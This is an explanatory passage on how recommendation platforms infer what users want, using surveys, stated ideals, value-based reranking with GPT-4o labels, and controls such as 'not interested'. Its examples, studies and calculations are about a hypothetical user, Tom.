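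These results depend on several other assumptions. To estimate how people behave towards items they value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They judged the network by whether its estimates looked sensible, and added the links after an earlier version gave implausible estimates. They recommend comparing the estimates with survey answers, but didn't do so in the paper. The figure for replies especially needs this check, because Epstein and colleagues later found that the posts people replied to on X had almost no relation to their values. The two studies measured different things, but the later finding makes it hard to be confident that someone who replies to an item has a 93% chance of valuing it.

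The choice of anchor also determines what kind of wanting the method measures. Tom doesn't press "See less often" on a gossip clip, because at that moment he wants to watch it, so the method would probably classify gossip as something he values. With this anchor, V is closer to a momentary want than to a reflective preference.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings to get closer to what users want on reflection. In their model, each item has an "enrichment" (its real value to the user) and a "temptation" (its immediate appeal), and the user picks the item with the highest weighted average of the two. A rating is also a weighted average, but they assume it gives more weight to enrichment, since people tend to think more when rating something than when choosing it. A system that has both choices and ratings can then estimate the two qualities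 separately.

The model also includes whatever the user could do instead of using the platform. Suppose Tom's choices give enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish lesson | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Travel video in Spanish | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Gossip on another app | 1 | 6.5 | 5.125 |

If the feed offers Tom the lesson, he leaves for the other app and gets an enrichment of 1, but if it offers the travel video, he stays and gets 5. The travel video is therefore the better recommendation, even though the lesson is more enriching. In one set of simulations, ranking by clicks did more good than ranking purely by enrichment, because it kept people away from something worse. When the alternative was better than anything on the platform, as for a student who should be revising, the best policy was to recommend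 something dull so that the user would leave.

Anwar and colleagues' ranking beat every alternative they tried, in simulations and on film ratings from the website MovieLens. But the MovieLens data don't record which films people had been offered, so the researchers simulated people's choices and assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The test shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

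### Why behaviour needs an outside assumption

Each of these methods relies on an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such an assumption is unavoidable. They model a person as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, forgetfulness and weakness of will.

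They then suppose that an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any platform knows. Even this leaves the person's wants open. Suppose Tom would watch gossip whenever it was available. All of these explanations fit:

| What Tom wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| Gossip | He does what he wants most |
| Spanish | He gives in to temptation |
| Nothing in particular | He acts by reflex |
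| To avoid gossip | He always does the opposite of what he wants |

More data can't distinguish between these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour from Tom in every case. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what Tom wants, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The reflex explanation needs little more than a program that reproduces Tom's behaviour. The explanation that he is perfectly rational and wants exactly what he does is almost as short, and the perverse version adds only a couple of minus signs. An account of his temptations is longer, because it has to specify which ones he resists and when. Even if someone found the right account, reversing both the wants and the planner would produce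 a rival of nearly the same length in which Tom wants the exact opposite. The claims about the absurd explanations have proofs that hold for any reasonable programming language, but the claim that the sensible one is longer rests on informal arguments, such as how hard it is to describe human biases precisely.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model contains a small version of the same problem. Suppose two users both have v = 4 and W = 1. Ana wants five clips on average and then gets carried along for one more (q = 0.8, p = 0.5). Ben wants two and gets carried along for four more (q = 0.5, p = 0.8). Both watch six on average, and swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so a platform could not tell them apart by session length, however many sessions it recorded. Yet Ana's utility per session is 14 and Ben's is 2. Asking each of them how many clips they had wanted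 to watch would tell them apart. So would the break described earlier, but only if the platform assumed that people leave at a break because they have had enough and not, say, because the break annoys them.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may be solvable. People constantly judge what others want and how rational they are, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions and plenty of data would be enough to infer the rest. Economists are working on assumptions of this kind. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), for example, the slow system always picks the option with the highest utility, and the fast system picks each option with a probability proportional to its attractiveness.

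This reply works well against absurd explanations, such as a Tom who always acts against his own wishes, which we can rule out without an experiment. But the argument about feeds is mostly between the first two rows of the table, and both describe ordinary people. Assumptions weak enough for everyone to accept aren't enough to choose between them, and stronger ones are open to dispute. For example, *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) assumes that the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self decides for how long. If so, a click is better evidence of what someone really wants than watch time is. YouTube's experience suggests the opposite, since retention rose after the company added watch time to clicks.

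Researchers with excellent data face the same difficulty. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses viewing data to estimate how much viewing Netflix's recommendations generate. It does not make precise claims about whether viewers are better off, on the grounds that different mechanisms could produce the same choices and have different implications for welfare.

The argument still partly applies to asking people what they want, because giving an answer is also a kind of behaviour. A perverse Tom would lie in surveys too. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with details as trivial as question order. Answers are useful only if we assume that people usually know roughly what they want and say so. That assumption is still much weaker than a theory of which clicks are impulsive. Anwar and colleagues' method assumes even less, requiring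 only that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do.

Some evidence also suggests that people know things about themselves that their records don't show. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that MovieLens users were better than recommender systems at predicting how they would rate films they hadn't yet seen.

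## Asking about single posts and turning the answers into a ranking signal

In an item-level survey, a platform asks a user about one particular item, such as whether a video was worth their time. People know things about themselves that their records don't show, so the platform can use the answers to correct what it infers from clicks. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou train models to predict such answers. Outside the largest companies, the use of surveys to steer feeds is "far from pervasive", according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. Writing good questions takes more work than logging clicks, the answers are noisy, and the interruptions annoy people. Many companies therefore survey users only to gauge their general mood.

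### What to ask

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions in the video feed of a large social media platform. They collected the answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025.

| Question | Answers run from | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Was this video worth your time? | "Completely" to "not at all" | 76,263 |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | "A great deal" to "not at all" | 58,872 |
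| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? (shortened) | "Very likely" to "very unlikely" | 63,708 |

Tom could honestly answer the three questions about a gossip clip by saying that it matches his interests a great deal, that it was barely worth his time, and that he is very likely to come back for more. When Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed eight Americans about the questions, seven could reliably tell the question about returning from the other two.

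How the answers related to each other also depended on the type of video. Overall, people's average answers on returning had a correlation of 0.63 with those on worth and 0.58 with those on interest. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself projects, the intention to return correlated more strongly with worth (0.69) than with interest (0.55). For celebrity, fashion and technology videos, it correlated more strongly with interest (0.65) than with worth (0.51). One would expect this if many people, like Tom, plan to come back for celebrity videos without thinking them especially worthwhile.

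At the workshop with staff from seven platforms, several participants said it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low standard, and the feed has already picked videos that the person will probably enjoy. If nearly everyone chooses one of the top two answers, the survey can't distinguish a video someone quite liked from one they loved. YouTube has used a scale that spreads favourable answers over four of its five options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

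Small changes in wording can also alter the results. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Users may be more willing to say that a post would anger others than to admit that it angered them.

### Which posts to ask about

Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys at random, at every position in the feed and after both skipped and watched videos. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective survey at Kuaishou. It asks users whether they are satisfied with a video, but only after they have watched seven seconds or half of it, so that they have seen enough to judge. But Tom scrolls past Spanish lessons in two seconds, so Kuaishou would never ask him about them.

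Random display fixes that problem but still covers only posts that the feed already shows. If Tom's feed has stopped including Spanish lessons, he will never get a survey about one.

Answers are also scarce. Kuaishou attaches its question to about 0.5% of video views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of the questions, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watched a hundred videos a day would answer at most three or four times a year.

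### Correcting for who answers

The people who answer a survey are not a random sample of those asked. Suppose a platform surveys 100 heavy users, of whom 40% are satisfied, and 100 light users, of whom 80% are satisfied. It gets answers from 20% of the heavy users and 5% of the light users.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Satisfied people | 40 | 80 | 120 |
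| Answers received | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Satisfied answers | 8 | 4 | 12 |

In truth 60% of these users are satisfied, but only 12 of the 25 answers say so, which is 48%. The usual remedy is to divide each answer by the person's chance of giving one. A heavy user's answer then counts 1/0.20 = 5 times, and a light user's counts 1/0.05 = 20 times:

(8 × 5 + 4 × 20) / (20 × 5 + 5 × 20) = 120/200 = 60%

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Its drawback is that the estimate now depends heavily on five people. If one of the four satisfied light users had tapped "no" by accident, the result would have been 50%. Researchers therefore often limit the influence of people with a very low chance of answering, and Bakhshi and colleagues trimmed their most extreme cases.

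A real platform has to estimate each person's chance of answering. TikTok has a separate model for this, which Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe in *USM*. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys a person has answered before. The researchers used its estimates to weight the answers when training a second model to predict dislikes. They judged the second model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen disliked video higher than a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

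Weighting raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google, 2020) also found that weighting improved predictions for groups with low response rates without making them worse for other groups.

The method assumes that people who answer resemble the people in their group who don't. If light users answered mainly when they loved a video, weighting would count each of those favorable answers twenty times and could make the estimate worse. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may answer at random, which weighting can't correct.

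Randomised experiments don't remove the problem either. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that answering is optional, so a change to the feed can alter who responds. If a new ranking irritated some users so much that they ignored the survey, average reported satisfaction could rise even though nobody was happier.

### Predicting everyone else's answers

A platform has answers for a tiny fraction of the posts it ranks, so it has to use a model to predict the rest. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the workshop's report, described this in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He said that the technology is the same as for predicting whether someone will click, though predicting their answers to a survey they never saw sounds ridiculous.

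But there is much less to learn from. In January 2026 Meta described how it deals with this on Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day it shows the question about matching interests in a random selection of viewing sessions and collects thousands of answers. Engineers weight the answers and convert each five-point rating to a yes or a no. They then train a small model, the User True Interest Survey model, to predict a yes.

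This small model sits on top of the large one that already ranks Reels. Its inputs are the large model's forecasts of what the user will do, along with information about the user's behaviour, the video and the user's interests. Most of the learning has already happened, so the small model only has to learn which combinations of inputs go with a good answer. For instance, it might learn that people seldom call a video a match if they are likely to watch it but unlikely to share it. But if two videos have identical inputs, the model predicts the same answer for both, even if Tom would love one and regret the other.

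Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had used before:

| | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct verdicts among all videos) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (true matches among videos labelled a match) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (true matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos were true matches. A rule that always predicted "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's previous rule. The new model is clearly better than both, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not true matches.

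Such errors are normal. According to the workshop, predicted answers typically correlate at about 0.2 with actual ones, so they account for only 4% of the variation. They can still improve a feed substantially because it has so many posts to choose from. Suppose a feed shows the ten posts with the best predictions out of a thousand. If the predictions follow a bell curve, those ten will average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2, the actual answers for those posts would average about half a standard deviation above the mean.

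In practice the gain may be smaller, because some of the correlation probably comes from certain users being easier to please than others. Knowing that Tom is easily pleased doesn't help to rank posts for him. To measure how well a model ranks posts for one person, researchers need several answers from that person, which they rarely have. Yu and colleagues got around this by checking whether their predictions matched each user's likes, dislikes and reports.

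### From a prediction to a place in the feed

When a platform adds predicted answers to its ranking formula, a bad prediction can put the wrong post first. Suppose post A has a click probability of 0.30 and a predicted satisfaction of 0.20, while post B has 0.20 and 0.60. If the score is the click probability plus w times the predicted satisfaction, B ranks above A when w exceeds 0.25, which is A's lead in clicks (0.10) divided by B's lead in satisfaction (0.40). If B's true satisfaction were 0.30, its lead would be 0.10, and B should rank first only if w exceeded 1. A platform that set w to 0.5 would therefore put B first by mistake.

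Bakhshi and colleagues reduce this risk by acting only on predictions they trust. Their model estimates the probability p that a user would say they were likely to return for more posts like this one. It learns from the clear answers only, because including the neutral ones made it worse. The system then adjusts each post's existing score:

- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p).
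- If p lies in between, it leaves the score alone.

The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of predictions above it would be right, and aimed for 60% below the lower threshold. If we used the satisfaction figures for posts A and B as values of p, B would get no bonus and A would lose 0.18β, so B would rank first only if β were above about 0.56. This method works well for demoting posts that people would probably reject, but does little for a post like B that they would probably quite like.

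When a user says that a video is unsuitable for the platform, TikTok asks why on a second screen, with options such as sexual, hateful, violent or uninteresting content. The model predicts each answer separately, so the company can penalise videos that users are likely to call hateful more than those they are likely to call uninteresting.

All these adjustments come after the system has narrowed the choice to a pool of candidates. If that pool contains no Spanish lessons, no value of w will put one on Tom's screen. Meta therefore also uses its survey model at the earlier stage, to revise each user's interest profile and fetch different videos.

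Kuaishou uses survey answers to train its main ranking model instead of adding a separate term for them. Li and colleagues worried that a few answers would have little effect among vast numbers of clicks, so they gave the answers their own small set of adjustable numbers inside the model. Training on either clicks or answers can't change the numbers learned from the other. A further training step then pushes the main model to score videos that people called satisfying above those they called dissatisfying. The final ranking comes from the main model alone, which makes it harder for outsiders to see how much the answers affect it.

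### Survey answers and retention

Companies are more likely to use surveys if doing so helps retention. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention. Other models were not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on whether the company counted views or sessions. Workshop participants knew of no clear public evidence on this.

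Bakhshi and colleagues have since built a model to predict whether someone would return the next day and watch more than a minimal amount. The model used 28 days of past activity, that day's activity, what the person did with the video, and facts about the person and the content. They then added the person's answer to one survey question and checked whether the predictions improved.

| | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
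|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. For users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

That is impressive for one tap on one video, but the answer may reflect the person more than the video. Someone who opens the app every morning will probably say "very likely" whatever they have just watched. The model could detect that habit from a regular user's activity data. It would have much less to go on for someone with little history, and in that group the answer outweighed every like, share and comment. A better test would compare answers from the same person, to see whether they are more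 likely to return after the videos they said they would return for.

Live tests avoid part of this difficulty by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and measuring what happens. The table shows results from four platforms.

| | Survey answers | Use of the platform | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Reels | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% | Integrity violations −0.34% |
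| Bakhshi and colleagues | No figure | Sessions per user +0.030%, like rate +0.169% | Reported content −1.36%, "not interested" −2.6% |
| Li and colleagues, Kuaishou | Satisfied +0.5% to +0.9%, dissatisfied −0.7% to −1.1% | Watch time +0.5% to +0.6% | No figure |
| Yu and colleagues, TikTok | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | No figure | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |

Survey answers were expected to improve, since the systems were trained to improve them. The fall in complaints is better evidence that people were happier with what they saw. An older test at Facebook also suggests this. In 2020 the company added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days.

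The effects on retention are tiny. The rise of 0.030% in sessions per user has a margin of error of 0.026, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, it comes to about one extra visit a year. Yu and colleagues measured a gain of 0.01% in long-term retention from an upgrade to their survey model. Meta says retention improved in its test of more than ten million users, but doesn't say by how much. Such small gains can matter to a company with a billion users. The results also show that a platform can ask people what they think of their videos without losing its audience, which is probably the more useful finding.

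Most of these tests were short. Kuaishou's lasted seven days, and the one by Bakhshi and colleagues lasted fourteen. In a preprint from October 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues presented their question as a way to capture users' longer-term intentions. In the version published in May 2026, they claim only "short-horizon" effects and state that the results don't establish value to users over a longer period.

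Short tests can also make a good change look bad. When YouTube began to demote tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first but later recovered. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who also contributed to the workshop's report, told Hendrix that the benefits of Facebook's quality measures took about two years to appear. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, most platforms don't run comparisons for longer than three months.

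### Whose aims the questions serve

If a company tries several questions and keeps the one that best predicts retention, its survey may serve the company's aim while appearing to serve the user's. The question about returning can be criticized for this because it asks users to predict what they will do. A smoker can truthfully predict that he will buy another packet tomorrow, and Tom can truthfully say that he is very likely to come back for more gossip. Of the three questions that Bakhshi and colleagues compared, the one about whether a video was worth the time comes closest to asking for the user's approval. But it did not improve their predictions of who would return, so a company that chose questions by how well they predict retention would drop it.

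Companies sometimes choose questions for the results they produce. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Workshop participants noted that a company can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial change. Reducing misinformation is a better goal than increasing visits, but in both cases the company had a result in mind when it chose the question.

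Timing is another weakness, since an answer given seconds after a video can be as hasty as a click. If Tom is still laughing when the question appears, he will say he is satisfied. Li and colleagues say their question captures the immediate experience of a video rather than long-term interests or values, and they regard this as an advantage.

Iyer replies that surveys still get closer than clicks to what people "want to want". He says that people, when asked, often call for more informative or higher-quality content than their engagement would suggest. The fall in misinformation at Facebook supports him, as does the fall in complaints in Bakhshi and colleagues' test, which happened even though their question was about returning. Stray adds that someone who keeps coming back for months or years is probably getting some value from it, so a question that predicts retention isn't necessarily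 a bad one.

This reply works well for clickbait. A misleading headline can get a user to click, but the user needs only a few seconds' hindsight to notice the deception. It works less well for Tom, who enjoys every clip but regrets the evening as a whole. If he honestly answered "satisfied" to forty clips, a platform that ranked by his answers would give him another evening like it.

Asking users later would help, because they know more by then. The dating app Hinge asks its users how a date went after they have met the person, when they know much more than they did when they swiped. Some platforms ask about a whole session at the start of the next one, and others have tried asking about people's ideals instead of about single posts. But broad questions are hard to use for ranking, because the answers barely change when the ranking does. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour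 "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. And if Tom says on Tuesday that Monday evening was a waste of time, the platform still has to work out which of the forty clips it showed him it should have left out.

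## Ranking by the ideals and values people state

Tom's verdict on a whole evening is hard to turn into a ranking of the next evening's posts. Two groups of researchers have tried to score every item using answers about more than what people want in the moment. One group asked people what they would ideally want to read, and the other asked about their values.

### Asking what people would ideally read

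In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. People rated on 100-point scales how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They also said how likely they were to read the article now and to save it for later.

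The researchers set aside ten of the articles to recommend from. For each one, they trained two models, one to predict a person's actual rating and the other the ideal rating. The inputs were the person's "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42 articles. The models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of simple tests on the inputs.

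The predictions were rough, missing by about 25 points on average. At least 55% of the time, a model's first choice was among the person's own top three, where guessing would achieve 30%. Personalising the choice also helped less with ideals than with actual wishes:

| | Best single article for everyone | Article picked for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual rating | 52.5 | 59.1 |
| Average ideal rating | 65.1 | 68.3 |

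With these ten articles, an editor who gave everyone the same worthy piece would have done nearly as well as Khambatta and colleagues' method, which they present as a way to serve each person's unique ideals.

For the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered the "read now" and "save for later" questions about the 42 posts. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to receive the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or a random one of the ten. People judged the recommendation and chose between reading it and reading an article drawn at random from the pool. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, so that the later ratings wouldn't come only from people who had wanted to read it.

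Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random article on every measure. The researchers then compared the two among the 2,504 people for whom the models' picks differed. The ideal model recommended personal finance tips more often than a paternity scandal, and the actual model did the reverse. The figures are averages on seven-point scales, except in the first and last rows.

| | Actual pick | Ideal pick |
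|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

So readers enjoyed the ideal picks less but rated them as time better spent, and they gave the two ratings minutes apart.

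Khambatta and colleagues preregistered eleven predictions, and ten came true. They had also expected the actual picks to make people keener to read similar articles, but they didn't. Among people who had turned the recommendation down and then had to read it, those given the ideal pick were slightly keener, by 0.27 points. Among people who had chosen to read their article, the type of pick made no significant difference. The researchers had made no prediction about this contrast, and it was only borderline significant, but it suggests that some people would want more articles like one they had turned down. Tom may be scrolling past Spanish lessons that he would want to continue if he started one.

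### From one article to a feed

Each person in this experiment had to read one assigned article. On a real platform, people skip articles they don't want to read, which could cancel much of the benefit. Suppose the scales run from 1 (no benefit) to 7, and people who skip an article gain nothing. Of 100 people offered the actual pick, 52 would read it and gain 2.20 points each, or 114 in total. Of 100 offered the ideal pick, 40 would read it and gain 2.91 each, or 116 in total. For time well spent, the same calculation gives 149 for the actual pick and 130 for the ideal pick.

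This calculation is crude because people who choose an article may get more from it than people who have to read it, and because the alternative in the experiment was another article from the pool, not closing the app. But it shows why a platform can't use the ratings alone to decide what to recommend.

The benefits are also entirely self-reported. People said they felt better off just after reading, but nobody checked whether they used the finance tips. Someone who thinks people ought to read about personal finance will probably, for that reason, give it a high ideal rating beforehand and a high "better off" rating afterwards, whether or not it helped. The payments were hypothetical too, and almost half the people in a pilot study said they would pay nothing.

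The researchers chose the ten articles because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed a lot, so the two models would probably agree more often on an ordinary mix of posts. But a large platform has far more data than 42 pairs of answers and could predict ideals more accurately. Khambatta and colleagues expect that this would make the effects larger.

No one appears to have published a replication, or a test on a live platform in which people received such recommendations for weeks. The closest later work tests something else. Kim and colleagues' 20 participants thought the ideal news feeds they built were better and more satisfying than a feed ranked by engagement, but they built them for imaginary people. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that modifies existing short-video feeds, among other things by removing kinds of videos the user has asked to avoid. The tool relies on preferences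 that users state and revise themselves, so it can't show whether a model can predict their ideals.

### Scoring posts by the values they express

A person's values change slowly, and they apply to posts that nobody has rated yet. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use Schwartz's 19 values to rerank people's feeds on X:

1. The person fills in a 57-item questionnaire that measures how important each value is to them, or sets a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). Either way, the system ends up with a weight for each value.
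2. GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. A post that contradicts a value gets 0, the same as a post that has nothing to do with it.
3. The system multiplies each rating by the person's weight for that value and adds up the products.
4. Posts with the highest totals go to the top, and tied posts stay in X's order.

The sum has the same form as an engagement formula, with values in place of predicted actions.

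Two of the posts that GPT-4o labelled show how the weights interact. In one, a former Amazon vice-president promises to explain how he kept getting promoted. GPT-4o gave it 6 for achievement and 3 for power. The other describes a tour of a Tesla supercomputer, and got 5 for achievement and 0 for power. If a user sets achievement to 1 and everything else to 0, the vice-president's post ranks first, by 6 to 5. If they also set power to −1, the supercomputer post ranks first, by 5 to 3.

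The posts all came from the person's "For You" feed, so X had already selected them with its engagement ranking. Within that pool, the method's order had little relation to X's. Among people who could move all 19 sliders, the two rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.06, so any two posts kept their original order about 53% of the time. The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That goes too far, because two unrelated rankings would also have a correlation near zero.

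### Recognising a feed and preferring it

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether people could tell that the reranking had worked. In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, each with twenty posts. One was in X's order, and the other put posts expressing one of the person's most important values at the top. Each person had to say which feed contained more of that value, and did this four times with different values. They were right 76.1% of the time, and 36.8% got all four right, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

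Some values were much easier to recognise than others. People recognised feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time and feeds ranked by independent actions 62% of the time. They did no better than chance on feeds ranked by respect, meaning not upsetting other people.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Moving still more sliders made little further difference. All the values share the same twenty places in the feed, so a feed that reflects five values slightly may not appear to reflect any of them.

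Neither experiment asked people which feed they would rather read. Someone can correctly identify the feed with more humility in it and still find it dull. The sliders provide some indirect evidence, since the weights people chose had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire scores. People seem to want their own values in their feeds, but only to a degree. In a separate study where thirteen people explained their choices aloud, one woman who cared about nature turned its slider down because she expected discussions of it on Twitter to bring out the worst in people.

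A related paper, *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing preference. It describes a browser extension that reranks X using a library of 78 values drawn from six published lists. Of twelve people interviewed after trying both a single list and the full library on their own feeds, ten preferred the full library, and many said they felt more in control. But this compares a larger set of values with a smaller one after one session with an interviewer, and doesn't show that people would keep using either in place of X's normal feed.

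### Praising learning and teaching something

Suppose Tom tells such a system that he values learning. Schwartz's list has no value by that name, so Tom sets the slider for the nearest one, "independent thoughts", to 1 and leaves the others at 0. That value includes the freedom to cultivate one's own abilities. The two candidates in his feed are a photo of a sunset with a caption about never ceasing to learn and grow, and a thirty-second clip on when to use the Spanish verbs *ser* and *estar*, which both mean "to be".

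The instructions to GPT-4o state that a post can reflect a value if it supports it. The caption plainly supports learning, while the clip just explains two verbs. With some plausible invented ratings, the result is:

| | Sunset caption | Spanish clip |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for "independent thoughts" | 6 | 1 |
| Score with the slider at 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Score with the slider at 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| What Tom learns | Nothing | When to use each verb |

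The caption ranks first at every positive weight. Only a negative weight would put the clip first, which would require Tom to ask for less learning.

A post expresses a value through what it contains, but serves a value through what it does for a particular person. The clip helps Tom only if he doesn't already know the rule, and it would be useless to his Spanish teacher. The tenth clip about *ser* would do little for anyone. The caption could even serve Tom's aim if it shamed him into opening his textbook. A rating based on the post alone can't reflect any of this.

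The gap also appears in the examples that the researchers labelled by hand to guide GPT-4o. For caring, they gave a 6 to a post about a child killed while carrying a white flag and a 4 to a post announcing research into women's health. These are sensible ratings of what the posts express, but a person who turned up "caring" hoping for a kinder feed would see the post about the child's death first. Someone else might want that, because they think caring about people means not ignoring their suffering.

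Better instructions to the labelling model could help a little, but researchers don't agree on what expressing a value means. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), a sentence that violates a value still counts as expressing it, and people label separately whether it is for or against. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which concerns chatbot answers, is stricter: the rater must ignore mentions of a value and judge only the actions, recommendations, tradeoffs and reasoning in the text. Under that rule, a caption that only called learning wonderful would score low. A caption that told people to read every day might still score high, but the clip might not, since it recommends nothing.

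Choosing different values would probably help more. The library in *Alexandria* includes "knowledge, informativeness", which describes what a post offers its readers and would suit the Spanish clip much better. Of the 44 people in an experiment who had the whole library, 88.6% set a weight for this value, more than for any other, and most wanted more of it. It was also one of five values that the extension suggested at the start. "Usefulness" was popular too, but whether a post is useful depends on the reader, and the model gives a post the same rating for everyone.

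People also see different values in the same post. *Whose Values?* measured how similarly two people ranked the values in a post and found an average correlation of only 0.201. GPT-4o without special training agreed with people even less, at 0.165. Training it on posts that people mostly agreed about raised this to 0.294, and adjusting for each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334. The measure understates agreement, because most values are absent from most posts and a small difference can reshuffle the whole ranking. But some of the disagreement is systematic. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Personalised labels can correct for this, but they still only predict what Tom would see in the caption, not what he would get out of it.

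Asking for ideal ratings avoids the need to define learning at first, because Tom would look at the clip and the caption himself and might give them 85 and 20. But the problem returns when the system has to score a post he hasn't rated. Khambatta and colleagues' models could recommend an article only because 898 people had already given it an ideal rating, whereas posts on a real feed may be minutes old. A platform would have to predict ideal ratings from what the posts contain, and so work out why Tom gave the clip 85. He may want to learn anything at all, or only Spanish, or only what he needs for a job interview in March, and each reason would lead to different recommendations.

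In the think-aloud study, people often came with a topic in mind and searched for a value that would produce it. One raised "achievement" to get posts about AI, and also got a motivational speaker. He liked the speaker, but someone else might have wanted only the AI posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people describe their values in ordinary language, which would allow them to set conditions, such as more caring only in political posts.

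Some aims can't be judged from a single post, so Kolluri and colleagues left "diversity of content" out of their library. Ideal ratings of single articles can't express such aims either. If Tom gives every Spanish lesson 85 and every gossip clip 40, a system that only picks the highest scores will show him forty Spanish lessons in a row, which he never said he wanted.

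## Buttons, settings and a choice of algorithm

If Tom's feed showed him forty Spanish lessons in a row, he could press "not interested" on one of them. This is a user control, a button or setting that directly changes what a user will see. Users can use controls whenever they choose, whereas a survey appears only when the platform chooses. Cunningham and colleagues don't count likes as controls, partly because other people can see them and users may press them for social reasons.

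### What a press changes

Muting a word has the simplest effect, since posts that contain it never reach the ranking formula. If Tom mutes "divorce", clips that mention it disappear at once, including a Spanish lesson on family vocabulary that uses the word. But the filter misses a clip about two actors who have "split".

"Not interested" usually changes scores instead. According to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), pressing "Show more" temporarily raises the ranking score of a post and of posts like it, and "Show less" does the opposite. (By March 2025 Meta had renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested".) The announcement doesn't give the size of the change or how long it lasts, and "posts like it" could mean several things. A clip about an actor's divorce resembles other clips about that actor, clips about other divorces, and everything else from the same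 gossip account, and Tom may be tired of only one of these.

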